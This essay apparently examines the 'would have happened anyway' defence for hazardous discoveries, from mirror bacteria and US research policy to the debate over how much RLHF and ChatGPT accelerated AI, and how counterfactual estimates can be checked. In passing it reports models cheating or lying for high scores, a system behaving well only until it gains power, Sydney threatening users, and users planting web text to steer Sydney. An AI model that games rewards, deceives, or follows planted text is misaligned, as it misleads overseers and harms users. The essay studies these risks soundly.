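In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria while the organisms were still hypothetical. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, and they might escape many of the defenses that people, animals and plants have against infection. Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that such organisms could be possible in 10 to 30 years, and that some of the group had spent years working toward creating them.

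Warning about a danger can give people the idea of exploiting it. Lewis and colleagues cite evidence that al-Qaeda started a biological weapons program because American officials had expressed so much concern about bioterrorism. But someone who read about mirror bacteria in 2024 and wanted to misuse them could not have made them, and governments and scientists had at least a decade to respond.

The warning also affects whether the discovery is inevitable. By October 2025, leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe, including several who had once planned to create mirror bacteria, agreed that nobody should do so (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Suppose that, once the tools exist, five laboratories would each have a 4% chance per year of creating the bacteria. The average wait for the first success would be a little over five years. If four of the laboratories gave up, it would be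 25 years. The scientists who renounced the goal were among those most likely to achieve it, so their decision changes the date by which a defender could say the discovery would have happened anyway.

Carnegie contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage, and finds that mirror bacteria offer no substantial benefit by most accounts. A laboratory that stops working on them therefore has less reason to fear that a rival will profit by continuing.

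The harder disagreement is over research that leads only part of the way to mirror bacteria. Mirror-image molecules have possible uses, such as in drugs that the body breaks down slowly. As *Mirror Life* (2025) describes, scientists prepared for meetings that September in Manchester and at the US National Academies to discuss where the limits should be, while Ting Zhu asked in a *Nature* commentary whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop. In its *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), dated 5 February, WHO acknowledged that scientists had begun early work toward mirror bacteria and listed mirror genomes and other enabling technologies as possible key steps. If scientists continue with those steps, even for good reasons, they will make the last step, making the bacteria, easier for anyone who has not renounced it. Later that month, Ireland (2026) was still asking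 in *Danger in the mirror* what was being done to prevent the catastrophe.

### American policy in 2026

The United States has since added a restriction on mirror organisms to its rules for dangerous research. In May 2025 an executive order required officials to revise or replace the existing policy on risky pathogen research within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement took almost fifteen months and came out on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

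The U.S. Government's new rules, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), ban federal funding for work that is likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. The list includes making an agent spread more easily, weakening a vaccine's effect and bringing back an extinct agent. A footnote adds creating mirror organisms. Research that only might have such a result needs a review by a new independent body, which agencies had until 18 October to set up. Until the new system is running, the 2025 order's suspension of this research remains in force.

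A funding ban works best in cases like the ferret studies, where one agency funded both teams. It would have been less effective against the other discoveries. The new rules don't cover experiments whose dangerous outcome experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely, and the mousepox team had told its reviewers that a lethal virus was unlikely. A similar proposal today might escape review, though the researchers would have to stop and notify their funder within 24 hours of realizing what they had made.

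The horsepox work had a private sponsor and was done in a Canadian laboratory. Michigan Public (2018), in its version of the NPR story, reported that the team presented the virus to the world as a fait accompli after more than a decade of official debate about such work. Under the 2026 rules, a university in that position would have to report the project to the US government if it also received federal money for life sciences research. If it received none, the government would only encourage it to adopt similar oversight and warn that not doing so could count against it in future applications.

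Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) object that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. That loss of preparedness would be harder to justify if foreign or private laboratories did the same research a little later. The U.S. Government calls for a worldwide end to such dangerous work, whoever funds it, but concedes that stopping all of it even within the United States would take further legislation.

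## Estimates of how far human-feedback training and ChatGPT sped up AI

People who use the would-have-happened-anyway defense rarely estimate how much later the discovery would otherwise have come. Such estimates do appear in a dispute among AI researchers about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict text from the internet, which makes it fluent but unreliable as an assistant. Developers then ask people to compare its answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and adjust the language model until the second model scores its answers highly. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

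Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, helped develop RLHF as safety research. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explained that the simplest plausible way to make AI do what people want is to have people evaluate its actions and train it on their evaluations. He did not expect this to be enough for very capable systems, because people can't always tell whether an action will turn out well, and a system might behave well only until it had the power to do otherwise. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they had no interest in what might go wrong afterward. He hoped a working version would get people to study the harder problems.

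The first project succeeded in 2017 with AI agents in simple simulated environments. A language model prototype that year did not look promising enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team at OpenAI, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Christiano's team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Colleagues then used it to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

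### Christiano's defense

Critics in the safety community said that RLHF had hastened dangerous systems by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano replied in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, that RLHF mattered little commercially. Developers could do nearly as well with imitation, which means training a model on examples of good answers, and could fix many obvious faults by cruder methods. He argued that RLHF would matter more as models improved, but that by then it would also be more certain that somebody else would have developed it.

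Either claim would be enough if true, so a critic has to answer both. If imitation works nearly as well, RLHF made little difference even if nobody else would have thought of it. If others were about to develop RLHF, its effect was brief even if the method was essential.

Christiano also argued that safety research in general would be expected to add little to the pace of AI, because safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up, and because adding people to the same problems at the same time brings diminishing returns. He argued that holding RLHF back would itself have been dangerous, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more suddenly.

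In a footnote he added long afterward, Christiano offered a "wild guess" about his own effect. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

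This guess covers only one person, so it isn't an estimate of the effect of RLHF as a technique or of the safety community as a whole. If a hundred people had each brought powerful AI forward by four days and their effects added up, the total would be more than a year.

### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, where much of this debate took place, objected in the comments under Christiano's post. He estimated that ChatGPT had sped up AI progress as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

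Christiano called the $10 billion estimate unreasonable, but he and Habryka meant different things by investment. Christiano was thinking partly of money going into OpenAI. Habryka meant all spending on AI in 2023, including what large companies spent internally, which he put at $200 to $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5% by that definition. They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result.

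| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | $10 billion is plausible | About $10 billion |
| How far it advances powerful AI | 1–2 weeks for a 2–5% rise in total investment, under a week if the rise lasts one year | 3–5 times as far as ordinary AI spending, because more of it aims directly at powerful AI |
| Other effects | Some further acceleration | Further rises in investment, and a small chance of a very large effect on the race |
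| Powerful AI arrives earlier by | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's multiplier accounts for much of the gap. Applying it to Christiano's one to two weeks gives three to ten weeks, before counting any effect on the race. Habryka had little evidence for the multiplier, and said he was hugely uncertain how much more a dollar of direct research speeds up powerful AI than a dollar spent on applications.

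The total they used was also a guess. Another commenter thought the major companies could not have found ways to spend so much in 2023, and suggested that together they spent about $50 billion. If total investment was only $100 billion, $10 billion was a 10% increase and should have had a larger effect. But Habryka had defended the $10 billion figure as a plausible share of the yearly variation in total investment, so a smaller total would also weaken his case for it.

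Christiano thought it better to ask how much sooner investment came because of ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had such an impact because the public had not noticed how good language models already were, and that people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about fifteen weeks after ChatGPT.

A simple model shows how those fifteen weeks could become a smaller number. Suppose that ChatGPT caused a surge of interest *L* weeks earlier than something else would have, and that AI progresses *k* times as fast once the surge begins. Every later milestone then arrives earlier by

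*L* × (1 − 1/*k*).

If *L* is fifteen weeks and the surge makes progress 25% faster, the milestones arrive three weeks earlier, which is within Christiano's range. If the surge doubles the pace, they arrive seven and a half weeks earlier, close to the bottom of Habryka's range. If the surge would otherwise have come a year later, they arrive about ten weeks earlier even with the 25% increase. Neither man used this model, but it suggests that their estimates could differ by a factor of five even if they largely agree about how AI develops.

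The fifteen-week estimate also favors the defense because it depends on OpenAI being the source of the next surprise. Had OpenAI skipped only the ChatGPT release, it would still have had a stronger model almost ready. But it would have had to present that model in a way that the public noticed, and GPT-3 had been available to developers since 2020 without causing a similar reaction.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed far more about RLHF than about ChatGPT. Half of Habryka's estimate would be four to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations, so on his view RLHF itself contributed almost nothing to the speedup.

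### How many causes can each be worth $10 billion

Christiano first objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would produce effects that added up to far more than the total. The existence of OpenAI, Google's decisions about language models and the original release of GPT-3 had also influenced investment, and he wrote that all the causes together have to account for 100% of the variance in investment, not 100,000%.

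He later pointed out that this argument was less damaging to Habryka than it seemed, because variances add up and effect sizes do not. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far a quantity typically strays from its average. When several independent influences act on a total, the variance of the total is the sum of their variances:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ².

Suppose yearly AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion. Measured in billions, its variance is 100² = 10,000. An influence that typically moves investment up or down by $10 billion has a variance of 10² = 100, so the total variance could include a hundred such influences. If the effects had to add up to $100 billion, there could be only ten. A hundred are possible because in any year some raise investment while others lower it, so they mostly cancel out.

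An event that either happens or doesn't accounts for even less of the variance. If ChatGPT had an even chance of appearing and would add $10 billion to investment, its appearance or absence would put investment $5 billion above or below its average. The variance from ChatGPT would be 5 squared, or 25, which is a quarter of 1% of the total.

This calculation assumes that the influences are independent, and some of them clearly aren't. If ChatGPT needed both a strong language model and RLHF, removing either would lose the whole $10 billion, so each has an effect of $10 billion even though their combined effect is also $10 billion. The two proofs of Parisi's conjecture are the opposite case, since their separate effects added up to zero. Separate effects can therefore sum to more than the total without anyone having made a mistake. The accounting shows that ChatGPT could have been worth $10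 billion, but other evidence is needed to show that it was.

### How good the substitutes were

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good examples and a similar model, text-davinci-003, with RLHF, which allows a rough comparison of the two methods. Christiano had seen tests that found a real but modest difference between the models. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had designed it for conversation and made it easy for anyone to try. Some users disagreed. One commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small tests of conversation, but ChatGPT seemed much better to him on the day it came out.

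Tests of average quality may also not measure what matters to a company. Habryka thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they said offensive or controversial things, and that RLHF gave developers finer control over this. Two models can do about equally well on ordinary questions even if one is much easier to provoke into saying such things, and a large company might release only the other one.

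Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in 2021, cites a stronger result against Christiano in *What just happened?* (2026). OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. RLHF is hard to call a minor improvement if it can make up for a hundredfold difference in size.

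The result is relevant to the dispute only if the larger model had already been trained by imitation, as Ngo believes. OpenAI calls that model simply GPT-3. If it means the original model, the comparison shows that InstructGPT's training as a whole was very valuable, but not how much RLHF added beyond imitation, because InstructGPT had learned from both examples and ratings.

The AI researcher Beth Barnes raised the further problem that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please the same kind of people who then judged it. Ngo at first thought this hardly mattered when the difference in size was so large, but in the comments he accepted that correcting for it could greatly reduce the hundredfold figure. He still thought it suspicious that Christiano's defense did not discuss the result.

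In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that became known as Sydney and threatened and insulted some users. The release looked like a natural experiment on the effect of RLHF. Habryka argued that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the best available alternative to RLHF, and that no company could sell the resulting product. On this reading, RLHF was what made chatbots viable.

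However, nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Habryka relied on guesses by another writer, Gwern, who also thought Microsoft had trained it badly. One commenter agreed, noting that Sydney often repeated itself, which older models trained without RLHF did not do. Sydney could also search the web, and some users put text online to influence its answers. Habryka offered to bet that Sydney's failures would stay much worse than ChatGPT's if Microsoft tried to correct them without RLHF. Such an attempt would have been a better test than the original release, which differed from ChatGPT in too many ways.

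### Whether anyone else was about to do it

Habryka recalled that before ChatGPT, Christiano had doubted that RLHF could matter much commercially, because if it did, companies would already have been working on it. Conjecture replied that research is not an efficient market. Few people were doing advanced machine learning, and they were under little commercial pressure before ChatGPT, so a valuable idea could easily go unused.

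Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step to get better answers. A small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text game that used a language model, knew about the technique a few years before most others did. Once it was widely known, laboratories began training models to use it, and the models' abilities rose considerably. But the example doesn't show that the technique spread late because people kept quiet about it. A commenter who had urged the research group EleutherAI not to publicize it now doubts that this made much difference.

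The same pattern could hold for RLHF. Habryka pointed out that no other laboratory focused on making AI more capable had set up its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He gave that interval as a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, since GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, and the longer gap strengthens his argument. He excluded Anthropic, which did use RLHF, because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

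He also overlooked DeepMind, which trained a chatbot called Sparrow with RLHF in 2022. Ngo's history shows that DeepMind wasn't an independent case either, so Sparrow supports Christiano less than it first appears to. Irving, who had led OpenAI's first work on RLHF for language models, also led Sparrow's development. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, later said he had expected the approach to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy." DeepMind was one of the most likely rivals, yet its head had no plan to do the same thing, at least until someone from OpenAI showed him that it worked.

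Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, would otherwise have come up with RLHF or something equally good. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after the success of GPT-3. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided working on RLHF if colleagues had convinced him that it would speed up commercial AI.

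Ngo adds that ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, an earlier project of Schulman's that let a model look things up online. One person around the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web." Schulman had presented WebGPT as partly a safety project, arguing that a model with access to sources would be more honest, and several safety-minded researchers joined him.

Ngo concludes from this history that the main people who might have done the work instead were also safety-minded researchers, who were likewise telling themselves that someone else would do it. By 2022 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all developed something like ChatGPT, with such researchers deeply involved at each. Because the three groups had the same origins, their results aren't independent evidence that the discovery was coming, as with the two bird flu teams that shared a funder. The researchers as a group made a large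 difference, even though each may have been replaceable.

Somebody outside this group might still have built a popular chatbot. By early 2022, Google had a conversational model called LaMDA, trained without RLHF. If Christiano is right that imitation was nearly good enough, LaMDA is a better example than Sparrow or Anthropic's model of what somebody else could have released. Google had not released LaMDA to the general public, though, so while LaMDA shows that Google could build a chatbot, it doesn't show that Google was about to release one.

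Anthropic also had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company held it back because it feared speeding up a race. An estimate of when someone else would have released a chatbot therefore has to account for companies' willingness to release one as well as their ability. Anthropic might have waited for years, or only until a competitor seemed ready.

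### Removing the safety-minded researchers altogether

In his exchange with Habryka, Christiano said that the best argument that safety-minded people had done harm concerned their involvement in training language models at all, rather than RLHF. By Ngo's account, Amodei, then at OpenAI, pushed to scale up the company's language models, and he led the work to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialized chips. He argued in part that safety research needed stronger models. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed the scaling internally, while Irving supported it.

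The estimated speedup is much larger when the comparison world leaves out all of these people. One commenter on Ngo's essay thought that the community had brought powerful AI forward by two to four years at most, compared with a world in which its members refused to join AI companies or advance their models. He reasoned that companies had been scaling up their models since 2012 and would have continued. This is a guess, like the others, but it is hundreds of times as large as Christiano's few days. Both estimates could be right because they remove very different things from the comparison world.

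The journalist Karen Hao goes much further in *Empire of AI*, arguing that only OpenAI, with its wealthy founders, its ideology and Sam Altman's skill at raising money, could have started the race to build enormous language models. Ngo disagrees because computing power keeps getting cheaper, so somebody would eventually have found it easy to train a large model. His objection limits how long the race could have been delayed without OpenAI, but the delay could still have been longer than weeks. Computing has to become much cheaper before an ordinary research group might try a project that once took a determined company.

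### Copying a model and developing one

The time that rivals take to match a new AI model is poor evidence of when they would have made it on their own. Defenders often cite it, arguing that if a rival can match a model within six months, the model was only six months ahead of its time. But the rival already knows that the approach works, as did the laboratories that confirmed fission within weeks. It can often also read a paper on the method or hire someone who used it.

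According to Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018, its leaders paid little attention to OpenAI's first two GPT models. They expected intelligence to emerge from agents that learned in simulated worlds, and Hassabis doubted the value of language without experience of the things it describes. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, says that Irving's arrival was decisive in changing DeepMind's approach. Irving knew that OpenAI had already built models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't say so openly, but he told his new colleagues that they had to do better. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

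DeepMind had been going in a different direction from OpenAI, although the dates of GPT-3 and Gopher alone might suggest that it had been close behind all along. Suppose that without OpenAI, DeepMind would have continued with simulated worlds for three more years and then needed two years to build a large language model. The lead time with respect to DeepMind would then be five years, even if DeepMind took only one year to catch up.

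A long copying lag can mislead in the other direction. A company that could have built its own model may choose to pay for access to OpenAI's, so its failure to produce a competitor for two years doesn't show that it needed two years. The same caution applies to the lag between the best commercial models and the best open ones, which anyone can download and modify. A government can use that lag to estimate how soon a dangerous ability is likely to spread after a company demonstrates it. But to estimate when the ability would have appeared without that company, the government has to know what the makers of open models were doing before the demonstration.

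### Whether a later start would have been more dangerous

Christiano's last argument was that a delay would have produced an overhang, or unused potential that can be exploited all at once. He would prefer the first systems able to transform society to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. If nobody would ever pay more than $100 billion, spending could still rise a hundredfold from $1 billion but only tenfold from $10 billion. Recognizing AI's importance early therefore leaves less room for a sudden jump later.

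Conjecture objected that people can't use up an overhang without discovering new abilities, which developers then build into the next generation of models. Ngo added that safety-minded researchers had used the overhang argument to justify faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit the overall pace. He called this a "bottleneck of the gaps," because the limiting factor is always whatever nobody in the community has yet decided to speed up.

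The supply of computer chips was the most plausible limit, but AI has since attracted enough money to loosen it. Ngo cites an estimate that investment in AI accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Many safety researchers also now take seriously the idea that AI systems could rapidly improve their own software without new chips.

A defender of the overhang argument replied in the comments that it was about how fast AI would improve after reaching a dangerous level, not when it would get there. If powerful AI arrives sooner, there will be fewer chips, so it should improve more slowly from that point. Governments and researchers would then have more months to work with systems that resemble the ones they fear. The argument would hold even if most of the improvement came from software. But he conceded that impressive products might attract more investment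 in chips, which would undermine the argument. Another commenter thought this was roughly what had happened, and the period of rapid self-improvement now seemed likely to coincide with the steepest growth in chip investment.

Defenders of the safety-minded companies can also imagine a world in which none of them existed. The scenario is coherent, but it is fiction and proves nothing. In it, cloud companies sell language models as dull office software, and nobody pays people to rate the answers or talks about catastrophe. Companies don't try very large models until the late 2020s, when chips are plentiful, and AI then advances faster than it did in our world while hardly anyone is watching for danger. This assumes that chips would have become just as plentiful without demand from AI companies. The scenario also removes whole companies, so even if it were accurate, we could learn little from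 it about the effects of RLHF or ChatGPT.

Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, made a more concrete case for the work in his reply to Ngo. He agreed that safety research had often made AI more commercially valuable, and thought this was almost inevitable because many of the worst faults in AI products are safety problems. But he wanted Ngo to count the benefits too. He said that today's systems mostly don't do the damage they could, and that they produce a readable record that roughly follows their reasoning. He also defended RLHF as the right first step, because nobody can tell whether a more complicated method works without comparing it to the simple one. Ngo answered that much of what had gone well was luck.

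The harm from an earlier arrival also depends on which weeks are lost. Christiano argued that bringing a surge of interest like ChatGPT's forward by a week does little harm, because people in 2018 were doing so little each week to reduce the risk. If everything afterward also happens a week sooner, people have just as long between the surge and the arrival of dangerous AI. A commenter on Ngo's essay drew the opposite conclusion from the same reasoning. The commenter argued that companies will eventually fix the faults that embarrass them, and that fixing those faults early doesn't give anyone more time later. An earlier surge instead shortens the quiet period before it, when researchers could have worked on harder problems that no company would pay them to solve.

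Christiano's exchange with Habryka partly supports the critics. Christiano had expected the more ambitious methods meant to follow RLHF to start working with fairly small models, but he was wrong about the model size by a factor of about a hundred. He said the most convincing argument against his work's impact was that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches better suited to small models. If so, starting early did little for safety, whether or not it sped up AI.

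Those follow-up methods have still not settled the matter. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them, and that none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet. He thinks the world should probably slow AI down now. This fits his earlier view that a week in 2018 was worth little, since he had always expected most useful safety work to happen when dangerous systems were close.

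## How far counterfactual estimates can be trusted

Christiano's and Habryka's estimates for ChatGPT differed by a factor of about five, and neither could observe a world without it to check whose was closer. Anyone who estimates when a discovery would otherwise have been made has the same problem. They are also prone to hindsight bias, because knowing that somebody did make the discovery tends to make it look more predictable than it was.

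### Judging the past with the answer in hand

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this bias in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal later reprinted (Fischhoff 2003). He gave students in Israel 150-word accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the account and estimated the probability of four possible endings. Others read an extra sentence that presented one of the four endings as what had happened, and this sentence was false three times out of four.

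Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. A Gurkha victory got 21% from students who didn't know the ending and 38% from those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons across four events, and the reported ending seemed more likely in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported ending also changed which facts seemed important, so students who thought the British had won gave more weight to the officers having learned caution from early defeats.

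Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and they still overestimated its likelihood by 9.2 points. Another 94 guessed what students who didn't know the ending had said, and knowing the ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points. A virologist who says after a result is published that everyone in her field could have predicted it is attempting the same task as those 94 students. Müllbacher and Lobigs called the mousepox result predictable only after it was published, although the earlier papers on a related virus give their claim some support that doesn't depend on memory.

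Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in FORRT's database of replications lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. The failures date from 2024 and 2025, and one concluded that the original experiment had "low replicability". Subtracting exactly 10.8 points to correct an expert's estimate would therefore be a mistake.

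Even a modest bias could greatly change an estimated lead time. In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling students how an event ended roughly doubled the odds they gave that ending. If hindsight did the same to an estimated 5% yearly chance of rediscovery, the estimate would rise to about 9.5% and the expected wait would drop from 20 years to about 10.5. Fischhoff's students weren't judging rediscovery rates, so this example illustrates only how sensitive the estimated lead time is to such a bias.

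Fischhoff acknowledged that some of the change may be justified, because an outcome can teach people something. But learning that a method works gives people little evidence about whether any rival was trying it.

### Experts and their theories

Fischhoff's students knew almost nothing about the events they judged, but Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow studied experts. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow 2017, first published in 2001), they questioned professional observers of world politics about turning points in history. A covering law is a general rule that explains a class of events, such as the rule that nuclear deterrence prevents war between great powers. Experts who were strongly committed to such a law, and who liked questions to have settled answers, were more likely to deny that events it explained had nearly turned out differently.

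A historian's theory of how discoveries happen could bias her judgment of whether one would have happened anyway. If she shares Merton's view that discoveries come when a field is ready, she may dismiss evidence that one depended on a lucky accident, because she thinks another accident would soon have led to it. A historian who believes in genius may be just as quick to dismiss evidence that rivals were working on the same problem. Asking several experts doesn't help much if they all hold the same theory.

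Tetlock and Lebow also found that experts could change their own minds by imagining alternatives in detail. In one experiment, experts considered how the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended peacefully, might have turned violent. They judged violence more likely when they divided it into specific kinds, such as fighting that stayed in the Caribbean and fighting that spread, than when they considered it as a single possibility. This technique, called unpacking, can counteract hindsight bias, but experts who explore many alternatives may give too much probability to too many of them.

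Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 70% chance that someone else would have made a discovery within five years, and a 30% chance of a longer wait. She then lists four reasons for a longer wait, such as rivals losing their funding or missing the significance of a result, and gives each 15%. Those add up to 60%, which brings her total to 130%. She could scale the figures down to 54% and 46%, but they would still be biased toward a longer wait because she broke only that possibility into parts. If she had instead listed laboratories that might have succeeded within five years, the bias would have favored the defense. An assessor should break down both possibilities to the same extent and require the total to be 100% from the start.

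### Why nobody can mark the answers

Ordinary forecasters can measure their accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and her average over many questions shows how accurate she is. Scores also show which methods improve accuracy. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments.

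A counterfactual estimate about a past discovery can't be checked against an outcome, because the alternative never happened. Fischhoff pointed out that nobody can disprove an estimate that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was 7%, or 98.6%. Only an estimate of 100% can be ruled out, since there was no war. The historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactual questions as "parlour games", but Futures of Science argues that historians can't explain anything without them. Anyone who says that a paper caused a weapons program, for example, is also making a claim about what would have happened without the paper.

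Testing forecasters on past events doesn't solve this problem. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a test in which AI systems forecast the answers to 1,907 resolved questions, using a frozen copy of the internet from before the answers came out. This keeps hindsight out, but it can only score forecasts of what did happen.

### Worlds that can run twice

Counterfactual estimates about a simulation can be scored, because the simulation can be run again with one thing changed. IARPA, an agency that funds research for American intelligence services, used this method in a program called FOCUS. It was due to begin in July 2018, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA*. IARPA explains in *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* that intelligence analysts learn from past failures by judging what would have worked better, but that there had been little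 research on how accurate those judgments were. IARPA had hundreds of people predict how complex simulations would have turned out under different circumstances. Its summary says the program helped analysts, but gives no figures.

*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021), a conference poster, gives some figures on an IARPA-funded counterfactual forecasting competition that was almost certainly part of FOCUS. Participants learned one of five simulations, which included the board game Stratego, and then worked in teams of three for 12 hours over six days. Each team answered 18 questions about three altered scenarios. Members first studied the outcomes of comparable cases. Each then built a causal model with at least five factors and made a forecast, which they could revise after discussing disagreements with their team.

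Widmer and colleagues compared ways of combining the members' answers. Including each person's first forecast as well as the revised one worked best, reducing the error score by 0.0066 compared with an unweighted combination. Giving more weight to people who had followed the procedure closely reduced it by 0.0052, and giving more weight to those who had taken a larger part in discussion reduced it by 0.0047. Weighting people by their teammates' confidence in them increased the error score by 0.0034, and weighting them by their accuracy about what had actually happened in the simulation increased it by 0.0019.

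These differences are small. If the teams' error score had been 0.2, the best method would have reduced it by about 3%. The comparison also doesn't show that the procedure helped, because every team used it. The most useful finding for judging discoveries may be that first forecasts were worth keeping. People made them after most of their causal analysis but before their teammates could influence them, so a panel assessing a hazardous paper should record each member's estimate before the members talk.

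Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026, *ForecastBench-Sim*) tested how well AI models forecast games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete. They copied a saved game at turn 60, made one change, such as giving a civilization 500 more gold, and let the game continue. All nine models they examined forecast the altered games better when told about the change, with average Brier score improvements of 0.013 to 0.062. In the unaltered games, errors in numerical forecasts were 4.8 times as large 210 turns ahead as 30 turns ahead. If real history is similar, an estimate of whether a rival would have succeeded within a year deserves more trust than an estimate for twenty years.

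Lee and colleagues also suggest running each game many times with different random events. This would show how often the same starting position leads to a given outcome, which is closer to a rediscovery rate than the result of any single run is. But they warn that the game's computer-controlled opponents follow fixed rules, so skill at predicting them may not carry over to people who adapt. Rival scientists do adapt, and an assessor often doesn't know who they are.

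### Biases that favor or hurt the defense

The researcher who made a discovery usually knows the most about possible rivals, but she benefits if there are many of them. She may honestly overestimate their number, as the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey seem to have done. Critics may benefit if there are few. Rivals also have an interest, since a scientist who lost a race may get some credit by saying she had almost finished.

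Because rivals stop working on a problem once someone else publishes the solution, an assessor may have only their word for how close they were. A rival who was six months from success can truthfully say they were working on the problem, but so can one who would have spent six years on it and failed. The assessor will underestimate the chance that the discovery would have happened anyway if they ignore both rivals, and overestimate it if they count both as near successes.

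Selective memory favors the defense more consistently, because disputes over priority make better stories than discoveries that nobody else was close to making. Suppose a field has 100 discoveries, ten of them multiples. If historians remember eight of the ten multiples but only 18 of the 90 singletons, 31% of the discoveries they remember are multiples, about three times the true proportion.

### Evidence to collect before publication

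Much of this evidence can still be collected between the discovery and its publication. A funder or journal could survey the laboratories most likely to be working on the same problem. It should ask about staff, budgets and experiments planned for the coming year, because asking only about general interest would produce too high a count. It should also ask who has tried the problem and given up, since failures are rarely published. The survey could tip off rivals, so it should include the hazardous topic among perhaps twenty others, and a neutral body should keep the answers confidential.

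The same body could find out how surprising the result was by showing experts the original proposal with several possible results and asking how likely each one is, without saying which occurred. These experts would be in the same position as Fischhoff's first group. If most of them expect the dangerous result, that is much better evidence of predictability than a letter written after publication. The experts would still have to keep the proposal secret, and a list of possible results can itself suggest ideas.

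Sealed records would help estimate how often discoveries that are never published are made independently. Laboratories could deposit dated accounts of hazardous results with a trusted archive, which would check whether any two described the same thing. Matching deposits would provide data on rediscovery like that from secret stocks of software flaws in computer security. A researcher who withheld her work could also prove later that she was first. But the archive would be an obvious target for spies, and it would undercount rediscoveries because it would miss military programs that never deposit anything.

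Forecasters could estimate how likely another group is to report the result by a certain date if the paper is withheld. There is some precedent for this. SciCast, a forecasting tournament in the IARPA-funded ForeST program, produced public forecasts for hundreds of events in science and technology. A question about a secret result would have to go to a much smaller group of forecasters.

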